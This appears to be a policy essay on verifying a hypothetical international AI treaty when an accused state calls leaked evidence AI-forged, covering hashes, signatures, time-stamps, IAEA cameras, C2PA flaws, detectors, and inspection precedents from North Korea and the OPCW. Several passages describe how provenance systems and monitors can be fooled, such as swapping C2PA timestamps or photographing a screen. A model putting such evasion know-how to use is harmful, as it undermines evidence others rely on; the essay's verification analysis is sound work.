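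Proving that the image is real does little to authenticate the log and the memo, because anyone can buy a picture of the site and a forger could have written both documents to fit a real building. The log still has to match something a forger couldn't have known, such as the dates on which the site was cool. Without such a match, a neutral government should treat the log as a reason to look further.

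If the employee has left State B and can answer questions in person, State B has to call her a liar, and the claim that AI wrote the memo becomes much less convincing. If she is still there, the accuser may have to leave the memo out of its public case.

The wording of the agreement could make this less important. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on how many chips a state owns is simpler to check than a limit on how it uses them, because the verifier only has to look for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues propose such a limit, equivalent to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Under that rule, the accuser would only have to prove that the building held more than that, not that a training run took place. If the council sent inspectors before State B moved the chips, the inspectors could count them. The log and the memo would then only have to justify a visit, which requires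 less certainty than sanctions do.

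## Can signed and time-stamped records make a denial fail?

State B can call the leaked log a forgery because nobody outside its data centre held a copy during the run. A hash, a digital signature or a trusted time-stamp could have changed that. These tools can defeat the claim that AI wrote a record after the event, but they can't show that the record was true when somebody made it.

### What each tool proves

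A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in a million-line log gives a hash that looks nothing like the old one. Finding a different file that matches a given hash would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. So if a file's hash matches one recorded last year, the file hasn't changed since.

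A cheat who writes the original file has an easier task. He can look for two logs with the same hash, one innocent and one damaging, publish the hash, and later reveal whichever log suits him. With SHA-256 this would still take about 2^128 attempts. With SHA-1, an older function, researchers found two files with the same hash in 2017, so an agreement meant to last decades needs a way to replace its hash function.

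A hash doesn't show where a file came from, because anyone can compute one. A digital signature partly does. The signer's software creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a log, the software computes the log's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the log, the signature and the public key can check whether the signature is valid. If it is, someone with the private key signed this exact log, but the check doesn't show who used the key or when.

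The person checking a signature also has to know whose public key it is. On the web, companies called certificate authorities vouch for that. Hostile states may not trust the same company, so they would do better to exchange keys in person and list them in the agreement.

A trusted time-stamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, though the file may be much older. To get one, the file's owner sends its hash to a time-stamping service, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result without ever seeing the file. To show that a record is no older than a certain date, its maker has to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that inspectors issue that morning. State B may still say that a service in the accuser's country set its clock back, so the owner should send the same hash to services in several rival countries.

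### A log that stays secret for a year

Suppose a verification body's meter records the power use of one of State B's declared data centres on 1 March 2027. State B regards the figures as a trade secret, so the body keeps the log confidential, but that evening it publishes the log's 64-character hash in newspapers in several countries. On 1 March 2028, during a dispute over a forbidden run, the body releases the log. Anyone can compute the hash of the released file and compare it with the printed one. If the two match, the log existed on 1 March 2027 and nobody has altered it since.

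State B can then no longer claim that someone wrote the log with AI during the dispute, however good AI was by 2028. It can still claim that the body invented the log on the day, that the meter was faulty, or that somebody fed the meter a false signal. The hash makes an invented log less likely, though, because a forger would have had to frame State B a year before the dispute, without knowing what other evidence would come out. In the earlier example, the match between the idle days in the log and the cool days at the site was convincing only if the forger couldn't have seen the heat readings. If the hash was printed before anyone could have seen those readings, the match counts as evidence.

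A power log may have so few plausible versions that an outsider could work out its contents by hashing each version until one matched the published hash. The body can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and releasing the number with the log. A dishonest body could also publish the hashes of two logs on the same day and later release only the damaging one. The agreement should therefore allow only one hash per meter per day. Each day's file should also include the previous day's hash, so that nobody can add, drop or reorder a day without changing every hash that follows.

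An accuser could use the same method to protect a source. If it receives State B's memo in March, it can publish the memo's hash at once, wait until the employee has left the country, and then publish the memo. That would show that the accuser didn't fabricate the memo in response to anything State B said in the meantime. It wouldn't show that the memo came from the ministry, since a forger could publish a hash too. The accuser also can't black out names afterwards, because the file it releases must match the one it hashed. To withhold some of the text, it can hash each paragraph separately, with its own random number, and later release only the paragraphs that are safe to show.

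### Cameras and meters in the inspected state

State B has the meter in its own building, so it has many chances to tamper with it. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The IAEA describes a worldwide network of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Its cameras have housings that would reveal tampering, three layers of cryptographic protection, and an inner component that guards the image sensor and the secret keys.

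*Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, by Baldwin, Sickafoose and other engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, explains how the signing works. Electronics close to the image sensor sign each picture before it leaves the housing, so an inspector who later finds the signature valid knows which camera took the picture and that nobody has altered it. The news site IranWire explained in 2021 that the seals on these cameras also stop Iran from denying what the cameras recorded.

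That is what an accuser wants, but the signature only protects the picture after light has reached the sensor. Baldwin and colleagues point out that it would still be valid if somebody put a photograph of an undisturbed room in front of the lens. One remedy is to place cameras in each other's view. Another is to shine spots of light into the room in an unpredictable pattern and check that they appear in the picture. The pattern does the same job as the inspectors' random number, because an old recording can't contain it. Baldwin and colleagues built a test rig in which a safeguards camera viewed a toolbox through mirrors, and a blue spot on the toolbox was easy to see even in a bright room. They had not yet automated the check.

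A power meter has a similar weakness. It can correctly sign the reading for the cable it is clipped to while State B powers the forbidden job through another cable. Inspectors would have to check the wiring, and could ask State B to start an agreed computation at a random moment to see whether the reading rises.

#### How both sides come to trust one device

The inspected state, or host, also worries that the device will send its secrets abroad. Brotz explains in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that specialists call the host's checks certification and the inspectors' checks authentication. Each side would like to be the last to handle the device. Brotz treats equipment as coming from whichever side last had sole control of it, so a meter that State B buys in a shop and sets up before the inspectors arrive counts as State B's.

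In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) proposed a way round this. Both sides agree on the design, as in Baker and colleagues' plan for monitoring data centres, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random for use and take at least one other home to examine, while the rest stay under joint seal as spares. Both sides then test the chosen copy together.

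Suppose State B offers ten copies, two of which it has doctored, and the inspectors randomly choose one to install and three to take home. They have about a 13% chance of installing a doctored copy and finding nothing wrong with the other three, and about a 53% chance of taking a doctored copy home and catching State B cheating. These figures assume that the laboratory always recognises a doctored copy and that nobody swaps one on the way. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the process can be cumbersome and expensive, since somebody has to keep track of every copy.

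Once both sides have approved a program, inspectors can compare its hash with the hash of the program on the device. If the two programs differ by even one bit, the hashes will differ.

Third countries still have to be able to trust the device's readings. If only the inspectors hold the signing key, State B can say that they signed an invented reading. Another Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solves this by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. In effect, every reading carries one proof that depends on the inspectors' secret and another that depends on State B's. The parties could forge a reading without detection only if they all acted together.

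No party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data either. If State B published its own key and claimed that anyone could now have forged the readings, the claim would fail because a forger would still need the inspectors' secret. The scheme protects only against tampering with the data, and it assumes that the measuring equipment works correctly.

MacArthur and colleagues' design rules exclude secret keys and "black boxes" from either side, presumably because a host can't tell what information an unreadable string of characters carries abroad. The Sandia scheme partly addresses this concern by leaving all the data readable to every party, but negotiators would still have to agree on how the device stores its keys.

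Signatures also help only people who can see the data. According to a 2011 IAEA handbook, individual states should not, as a general rule, receive detailed information from the agency's equipment, so a government outside the dispute would have to rely on the agency's word. An agreement on AI could instead let the verification body release the signed readings for a particular day once a state claims they are forged.

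The equipment also has to last. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, wrote that the IAEA had first fielded its then-current cameras in 2010, would probably need new ones from 2025, and expected the new ones to work for at least ten years. A state that hosts a device for ten years has that long to look for a way to extract its key.

### Signed photographs and the C2PA standard

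The undeclared site where State B's run took place would have no safeguards cameras or meters, so most evidence from there will come from people and cameras outside the agreement. Some of them could also sign their pictures. The main standard for signing pictures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Use of its system is voluntary (C2PA, 2025).

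A camera or editing program that follows the C2PA standard attaches "Content Credentials" to a file. These can record what made the picture, when and where, and whether anyone edited it. The camera or program signs them along with a hash of most of the file, and the viewer's validator software checks the signature. C2PA acknowledges that this offers no protection if somebody removes the credentials completely. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), in guidance written with Australian and other agencies, describes a more durable version that adds an invisible watermark and a fingerprint of the picture so that a viewer can recover missing credentials.

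In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, and conclude that it fails to meet even its own security goals. State B could use their findings to dispute a signed photograph of its cooling units on several grounds.

Someone denying a signed record could claim that its date is wrong. In C2PA, the time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to an image, and validators displayed the altered date without a warning. An attacker could not change the date of a hash printed in last year's newspaper this way.

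State B could also say that someone had misused the camera's key. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, the document used to authenticate its key. Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes the check for revoked certificates optional to protect users' privacy.

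Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the GPS data outside the signed part of the file so that people can remove it later for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues put in a false location, and a validator displayed it. Credentials can also expire. A picture from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. A state accused of an old violation could point to the failed check as a sign of forgery.

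This analysis is a preprint, but its demonstrations on particular files make it easier for others to test. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the suggested fixes, while version 2.4, of April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. Golaszewski and colleagues criticize how C2PA combines its parts, but find no fault with the underlying cryptography. A verification body with a few thousand devices of its own could insist on checking every key and protecting the whole file, since it would not have to consider the privacy of millions of phone users. It would be unwise to base an accusation on C2PA credentials alone.

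Even if the signing system were flawless, State B could still argue that the image was faked using Baldwin and colleagues' method of placing a photograph in front of the lens. A camera that takes a picture of an AI-generated image on a screen can truthfully sign it as a photograph.

### Why watermarks and AI detectors don't settle the matter

Credentials record the history of genuine pictures, while watermarks usually mark fakes. Governments have begun to require such marks. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra's *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India has required online platforms since February 2026 to label synthetic content and embed permanent markers in it. Such rules don't bind an intelligence service that wants to frame State B, so in a dispute between states the lack of a watermark is almost no evidence that a picture is genuine. In his slides, Glaser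 similarly calls watermarking synthetic media "easy" but thinks it misses key concerns, and would ideally mark all authentic media instead.

A watermark can also make a real picture look fake. State B could take the accuser's satellite picture, run it through an AI tool that changes almost nothing but adds the tool's mark, and circulate the marked copy as proof that the picture is synthetic. The satellite operator's original would expose the trick, but some people would see only the copy. The marks that Google Earth's short-lived image generator added to its pictures would not help against this.

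Detectors look for traces of AI in the file, so they need no cooperation from whoever made it. But the traces change. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which detectors lose accuracy on new generators, new subjects and files that have passed through other equipment. One detector from 2024 scored 89.6% overall but only 64.3% on re-digitised images, such as photos of a screen, which is how leaked pictures often reach the public.

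A skilled forger makes detectors even less useful. In the earlier calculation, a neutral government that put the forgery rate at 10% was 56% sure that State B was cheating. If the evidence is a recording and it passes a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, the government should be 92% sure. But a forger with a state's resources can test drafts against every detector on the market and release only one that passes. If the forger always succeeds, the government should be about 54% sure, slightly less than before the test.

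State B can also pick its test. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will flag the accuser's recording. State B can publish that result and ignore the rest, much as Venezuela's minister cited a chatbot. Jia and colleagues think a detector's score may be good enough to decide which files to examine first, but is far too weak to support a public accusation. By the same reasoning, it is too weak to support a public denial.

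### When most genuine records carry signatures

Signing protects the records that carry signatures and makes the others look worse. Darapaneni and colleagues model this for political recordings. They ask how likely an unsigned recording is to be genuine if it has passed a detector. The answer depends on the detector's accuracy and on two shares. One is π, the share of all recordings in circulation that are synthetic, and the other is c, the share of genuine recordings that carry a verifiable signed history. They assume that nobody can forge such a history. Without a detector, the chance that an unsigned recording is fake is

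π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − c)).

If 200 of 1,000 records are fake and nobody signs anything, an unsigned record has a 20% chance of being fake. If the makers of the 800 genuine records sign 90% of them, the unsigned records are the remaining 80 and all 200 fakes. An unsigned record then has a 71% chance of being fake, although the number of fakes has not changed.

| Genuine records with a signature | Unsigned genuine records | Fakes | Chance that an unsigned record is fake |
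|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 90% | 80 | 200 | 71% |
| 99% | 8 | 200 | 96% |

As more genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned one becomes more likely to be synthetic. Detectors reduce this effect but don't remove it. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if 30% of recordings are synthetic and 90% of genuine ones are signed, an unsigned recording that passes a good detector is genuine 69% of the time. If no recordings were signed, the figure would be 96%.

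Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as the total probability that an unsigned recording is fake. This is broader than the extra credibility a false denial gains from AI, because some records were forged long before AI. Their π is a share of all records in circulation, so it also differs from the forgery rate in the memo calculation.

The model assumes that no fake carries a valid signature, which the Nikon case shows is too optimistic. But relaxing this assumption has a fairly small effect. If one in ten fakes carried a valid signature and 90% of genuine records were signed, a signed record would still be genuine about 97% of the time.

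#### Leaks

Darapaneni and colleagues think provenance is working as intended when unsigned recordings lose credibility. An election campaign that wants people to believe a recording will learn to sign it. An employee who leaks a memo usually can't sign it. She may have only a printout or a photograph of a screen, or she may have to strip the file's credentials because they would identify her computer. Email is a partial exception, since many mail servers sign outgoing messages automatically and a copied message can keep the signature.

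For the memo, c should be the share of genuine leaks that carry signatures. If almost none do, the missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery, and the chance that the memo is fake is about the share of such leaks that are fake. State B's friends might instead reason that most genuine records are now signed, and conclude that the unsigned memo is 71% likely to be a forgery. Careful analysts would see the mistake, but a public that has learned to distrust anything without credentials might not, and State B would have good reason to encourage that distrust.

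#### Records that the accused state signs

Another problem with the job log is that State B decides what its own computers sign. It can sign the log of every lawful job and run the forbidden one on machines that sign nothing. If the forbidden run's log leaks, State B can truthfully say that its official logs are all signed and this one isn't. A forged log would be unsigned, but so would a real log of a hidden run, so the missing signature shouldn't sway a neutral government either way. The model leaves this out because it uses one value of c for all genuine records, whereas here the most incriminating records are the least likely to be signed.

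A leaked log that does carry State B's signature would be much stronger evidence, since a forger would have needed the private key. To deny the log, State B would have to say that somebody stole the key. It could revoke the key and claim that the theft happened before the run began. If the accuser had the signed log time-stamped before the revocation, State B couldn't say that a forger made it after the revocation, but it could still claim an earlier theft.

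State B's signature on evidence in its own favour proves little, because State B can sign a false log as easily as a true one. The same goes for video from its own security cameras. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, an industry specification for such cameras, lets a viewer verify that nobody has altered a video since it was signed, but not whether State B staged the scene.

The agreement could reduce these problems by taking control of signing away from the accused state. It could require every declared machine to send the verification body a hash of its log each day, including days when it does no work. A machine that sends nothing then leaves a gap that State B has to explain. The rules of proof could also set how much weight a missing signature deserves. For undeclared machines and leaked files, the body can at most time-stamp and sign what it receives on the day it arrives. After that,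 nobody can alter the file unnoticed, and the body can account for everyone who has held it. State B can still dispute where the file was before that day.

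## Can an inspection settle what a disputed file cannot?

State B can argue for months about where a leaked log was before the verification body received it. The body can avoid that argument if it uses the log only to choose which building to visit. Similarly, an anonymous tip may justify a police search, but a court convicts on what the officers find. If inspectors enter State B's undeclared site and count a thousand chips, nobody needs to establish where the log came from.

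The neutral government that read the memo was 93%, 56% or 29% sure of State B's guilt, depending on the forgery rate it assumed. Suppose inspectors would find undeclared chips 90% of the time if State B was cheating, and 0.1% of the time, through error or fraud, if it was innocent. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Forgery rate assumed for the memo | Before the inspection | If inspectors find chips | If inspectors find nothing |
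|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 99.99% | 56% |
| 10% | 56% | 99.9% | 11% |
| 30% | 29% | 99.7% | 4% |

If inspectors find the chips, that practically settles the dispute about the memo. If they find nothing, the government could still be anywhere between 4% and 56% sure, and the memo matters as much as before. An accuser who is right therefore gains from an inspection only if inspectors get in while the chips are still there.

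### North Korea, 1993

The IAEA tried this approach in North Korea, whose agreement to let the agency check all its nuclear material took effect in April 1992. The government declared a nearly finished plant, the "Radiochemical Laboratory", where it said it had separated a small amount of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), its director general, Hans Blix, compared the two to gloves that didn't match. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. Inspectors couldn't tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium weighed grams or kilograms.

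North Korea had handed over this evidence willingly. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former inspector recalls that the agency had only just acquired the sampling technique through its work in Iraq. The North Koreans let inspectors wipe surfaces because they didn't know how much the wipes would reveal.

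Another government's intelligence then suggested where the missing waste might be. In September 1992 two agency officials visited a building that their hosts said had one storey, and saw military equipment there. Satellite pictures taken during construction later revealed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second site being covered with earth, its road removed and trees and shrubs planted on top. Its layout resembled a waste store near Baghdad that the agency knew. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

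Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a "special inspection" of both sites on 9 February 1993, a step the agency had never taken at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that the sites were military. Agency staff showed the satellite pictures to the IAEA's Board of Governors in closed session, and on 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month.

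On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its statement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it said that the United States had fabricated the "intelligence information" behind the request.

The charge of forgery seems to have made little impression on the Board. Six days later it adopted, without a vote, a resolution expressing full confidence in Blix and his staff. The agency's case had begun with samples from North Korea's own plant, and the pictures only showed where to look next. If the pictures had been fake, North Korea would still have had to explain the samples, and it could have exposed the fakes by letting inspectors dig. In its letters that March, North Korea denied that the inconsistencies existed but did not accuse anyone of tampering with the samples.

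On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. North Korea had broken its duty to cooperate by denying access, and the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The Board did not say how much plutonium was missing or what North Korea had done with it, but the breach it found was beyond dispute because North Korea had put its refusal in writing.

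The finding didn't get inspectors into the sites. In May the Security Council passed a resolution by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations page. The resolution urged North Korea to reconsider and imposed no penalty. According to the IAEA, even the declared plants then went uninspected between September and December 1993, when Blix told the Board that the agency's checks in North Korea had deteriorated further. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) describes new digging at the buried store, which inspectors had still never entered, and warns that demolition or new building there would make past activity harder to check.

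### Why states do not ask

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure that looks stronger. Any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. No state requested one between the Convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Two years after the attack on Douma, Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory".

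States have since kept to milder steps. In May 2026 France referred to a joint request for clarification that it and other parties had submitted in March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In November Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* calls on the OPCW to identify those responsible. The record of 2025 therefore probably still stands.

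The need for a government to make the accusation explains the unused procedure better than deterrence does, since Syria used sarin during these years. The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation, as the director general reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). A government that asks for a challenge inspection confronts the accused state and its allies, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

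Governments also have gentler options, and have asked the OPCW for other kinds of mission in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. The former IAEA inspector in PNNL's series says nobody had wanted to use the agency's special inspections either, because a request marked a state as a suspect. Each year without a request probably makes the first one look more hostile.

The inspectors might also arrive late. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the Convention's 193 parties had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter, and 107 had supplied no information on the radio frequencies a team could use. The OPCW is also short of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that the organisation lacked a quarter of its annual budget in November, mainly because the United States had not paid its full share, and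 planned to pause operations in December.

### The Uppsala proposal for automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 essay published by Uppsala University, looked for lessons in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms have the parties inspect each other. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. In treaties with more parties, 47% of the mechanisms use inspectors from an international institution, compared with 5% in two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often.

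Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That is plausible, but the database records only what negotiators wrote, so it cannot show whose findings people believed. International inspectors can also be accused of political motives, as when North Korea accused IAEA officials of joining an American plot.

They also report that only two-party treaties in the data ban concealment or promise not to interfere with other parties' satellites. If so, *Article X* of the MIRI researchers' draft, which contains both provisions, would be new for a treaty with many parties. The count seems incomplete, however, because the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe had more than twenty parties and contains both. The work came out of a two-day research event, so its percentages are best read as rough.

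Their main recommendation is that inspections under an AI treaty should not depend on a government's willingness to accuse another state. They think that formal challenge inspections go unused when the suspected state has a great power as its patron. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection.

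This would help in a case like State B's because no rival government would have made the accusation, so State B couldn't easily blame a rival's spies. The trigger would also be a measurement taken by a published method, so nobody would have to vouch for an anonymous employee.

The difficulty is false alarms. If the network checked 500 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1% of the checks, it would trigger 260 needless inspections a year. Keeping the total under 20 would require fewer than one false alarm in 1,300 checks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work. Grid data might also miss an undeclared site with its own generators, and a state that controls its grid operator can falsify the figures.

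North Korea also shows the limit of the idea. The IAEA's director general requested the inspection based on the agency's own samples, without waiting for a government to accuse anyone. The obstacle that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to remove was therefore already gone, but North Korea still kept the inspectors out.

### The inspection rules in the draft treaty

Under *Article X*, either a party or the new agency's own analysts can bring a suspicion to the Executive Council, so no government has to make a public accusation. But a majority of the council must approve each inspection, so the United States and China can each veto one while they are the only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. A government that would never request an inspection might also be reluctant to vote for one.

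Once the agency calls the inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to give access. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This is much faster than anything the IAEA managed in 1993, but the 24 hours start only after the council votes. A state that sits on the council, or has an ally on it, would know about the possible inspection while the members were still deliberating. The officials would also need visas, entry points and transport agreed in advance, or the 24 hours would pass before anyone reached the site.

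The inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, who come from lists the agency keeps. This makes it harder for State B to call the inspectors enemy agents afterwards. It also lets State B stall by rejecting names, unless it has to accept the list beforehand. *Article X* does not explain who takes the accuser's place when the agency's own analysts raised the suspicion.

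The draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one party's territory, and the council can change that number by majority vote. The limit addresses an objection to treating an accusation as only a reason to inspect. If weak evidence is enough to trigger an inspection, a state could forge a memo to get foreigners into a rival's most sensitive building. North Korea said in 1993 that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage and that demands to inspect one military site after another would follow. The cap limits how often anyone can misuse inspections this way, and inspectors may pass on only what concerns the treaty. The council would still have to ask whether a memo was authentic before it voted, but it could act on much weaker evidence than it would need for sanctions.

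### What would remain after a training run

Making plutonium leaves waste, and processing uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. A training run produces a file. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would cross a 10-gigabit link in under three minutes. Officials searching vehicles at the gate would not see that transfer. State B could wipe the logs just as quickly and destroy the keys to any encrypted copies, all within the 24 hours the draft allows.

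Chips are harder to move. They usually come in servers of eight, so a thousand would fill 125 machines weighing roughly 130 kilograms each, about 16 tonnes in all. State B could load them onto lorries in a day, but could do so secretly only if nobody was watching the road. The cooling units, heavy cables and transformers would stay behind, and the chips' delivery papers might too, although State B could destroy those. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that, among the things needed to build AI, computing hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical.

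An inspection can also reveal a contradiction like Blix's mismatched gloves. If State B has declared 1,000 chips and inspectors count 2,000, the count contradicts State B's own declaration, and it no longer matters whether the memo is authentic. That count would prove a breach of a limit on chips outside monitored sites, but if the limit covered only training, inspectors would also have to work out what the chips had been used for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would need the skill to tell these uses apart, and the essay puts the pay of senior AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for international inspectors.

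Witnesses and paper records last longer than logs. The OPCW (2026) reported that since March 2025 its staff had visited 20 sites in Syria, interviewed experts from the old chemical weapons programme and collected about 6,000 documents. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over more than 50,000 further pages. The OPCW thought Syria might have been required to declare at least two of the sites. According to The Straits Times, inspectors and the authorities have also found large quantities of chemical weapons that Assad's government never declared.

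All of this came to light after Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW had run missions in Syria throughout the previous decade, but the government keeping the secrets was still in power. An inspection of State B under its present rulers could likewise miss a violation, which is why a neutral government remains 56% sure after an empty search, even on the strict reading of the memo in the first table. Engineers could still talk later, and *Article X* would have parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families so that some could talk without waiting for the government to fall.

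### The claim that inspectors planted the evidence

State B could respond to a damaging find by claiming that the inspectors planted it. The claim is weak if the find is a room full of chips, since nobody can smuggle 16 tonnes of servers past the guards. It is much stronger if the find is a log on a storage drive, which an inspector could have carried in a pocket.

Distrust of the inspectors would also make a find less convincing. If a government thinks that inspectors would "find" undeclared chips in 5% of innocent states, rather than the 0.1% assumed in the first table, a find leaves it 96% sure if it puts the memo's forgery rate at 10%, but only 88% sure if it puts the rate at 30%. If it suspects that whoever forged the memo also has an accomplice on the inspection team, the find adds even less, for the same reason that a log from the same forger added nothing to the memo.

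The main defence is a chain of custody, which the OPCW already trains chemical inspectors to keep for every sample. The OPCW can also send samples to a network of outside laboratories. For a drive, each side could keep an identical copy, and both could sign its hash before anyone left the building. State B's officials would have watched the copying, but they could still claim that someone had altered the drive earlier that day. Witnesses from both sides would therefore need to watch the search from the moment the inspectors entered.

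### How far a refusal counts as evidence

State B may decide that refusing an inspection is safest. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to treat a state that won't cooperate. Others could presume that it is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

The presumption depends on how often innocent states would refuse. If 80% of guilty states and 20% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the neutral government's estimate from 56% to 83%. If half of innocent states would refuse, the estimate rises only to 67%. The memo also still matters after a refusal, whereas a find makes it irrelevant. A government that had put the forgery rate at 30% would go from 29% to 63% if 20% of innocent states would refuse, which is well short of the certainty it might want before imposing sanctions.

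An innocent state can have good reasons to refuse an inspection. The building may also house a weapons laboratory or an intelligence service, or the state may think the accuser forged the memo to see inside. North Korea gave reasons of this kind. It was technically still at war, American and South Korean forces were holding a large exercise, and it said it could not open its military sites to an enemy. Some of this was true, and an innocent state could have said the same.

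The verifier can make a state's reasons for refusing an inspection less convincing by offering access that answers them. In March 1993 Blix told North Korea that he would discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples. An AI inspector could agree to see only the hardware. State B would cover the screens and cut the network cables, and the team would just count chips. Suppose that only 5% of innocent states would refuse even that, while 80% of guilty ones still would. A refusal would then raise the neutral government's estimate that State B is guilty from 56% to 95%. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, where possible, as a best practice. If State B had agreed to do that, it couldn't easily refuse an inspection by saying that the building also housed a weapons laboratory.

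If a refusal counts as a violation, the council does not have to guess at State B's motives. It has to establish only that it asked for access and that State B refused, and AI does not make either fact doubtful. But if State B expects heavy sanctions for a forbidden run and only a reprimand for refusing an inspection, it will refuse. North Korea could reasonably have made that calculation in 1993. Making the two penalties equal would remove this incentive, but it would also punish an innocent state for protecting a real secret, so the equal penalty should apply only after the state has turned down an offer of limited access.

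### State B opens the door, or does not

The accuser should therefore ask for a visit when it publishes the satellite image, and use the log and memo only to tell the council which building to enter and what to count. If State B runs a weather centre there, letting inspectors in is the quickest way to prove it. If it repeats that AI made all three items but won't let anyone see the roof or the room beneath it, its denial becomes much less credible, because an innocent state would normally want to show that the picture was false.

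State B may do better to delay the vote, empty the building and then invite inspectors in. They would find bare racks, a new power line and enough cooling for a thousand chips. They could ask where the machines were and interview the electricians, and satellites might have photographed the lorries that took the machines away. State B would say that it had ordered equipment that never arrived, and the inspectors could not prove that a training run had taken place. But State B could no longer claim that the site was an AI fabrication, because it had shown it to the inspectors.

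## Who must prove what when a state says the evidence is forged?

A government that calls evidence forged is sometimes right. In early 2003 Iraq denied having agreed to buy uranium from Niger, and the papers describing the deal proved to be crude fakes. A fair rule for such disputes has to allow an objection like Iraq's and reject an empty one like State B's.

### The Niger papers

On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of papers describing a July 2000 agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them, according to a CIA chronology in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted the deal and warned the CIA in January 2003 that the papers might be forgeries. The CIA had still not checked them when George W. Bush told Congress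 on 28 January that, according to Britain, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

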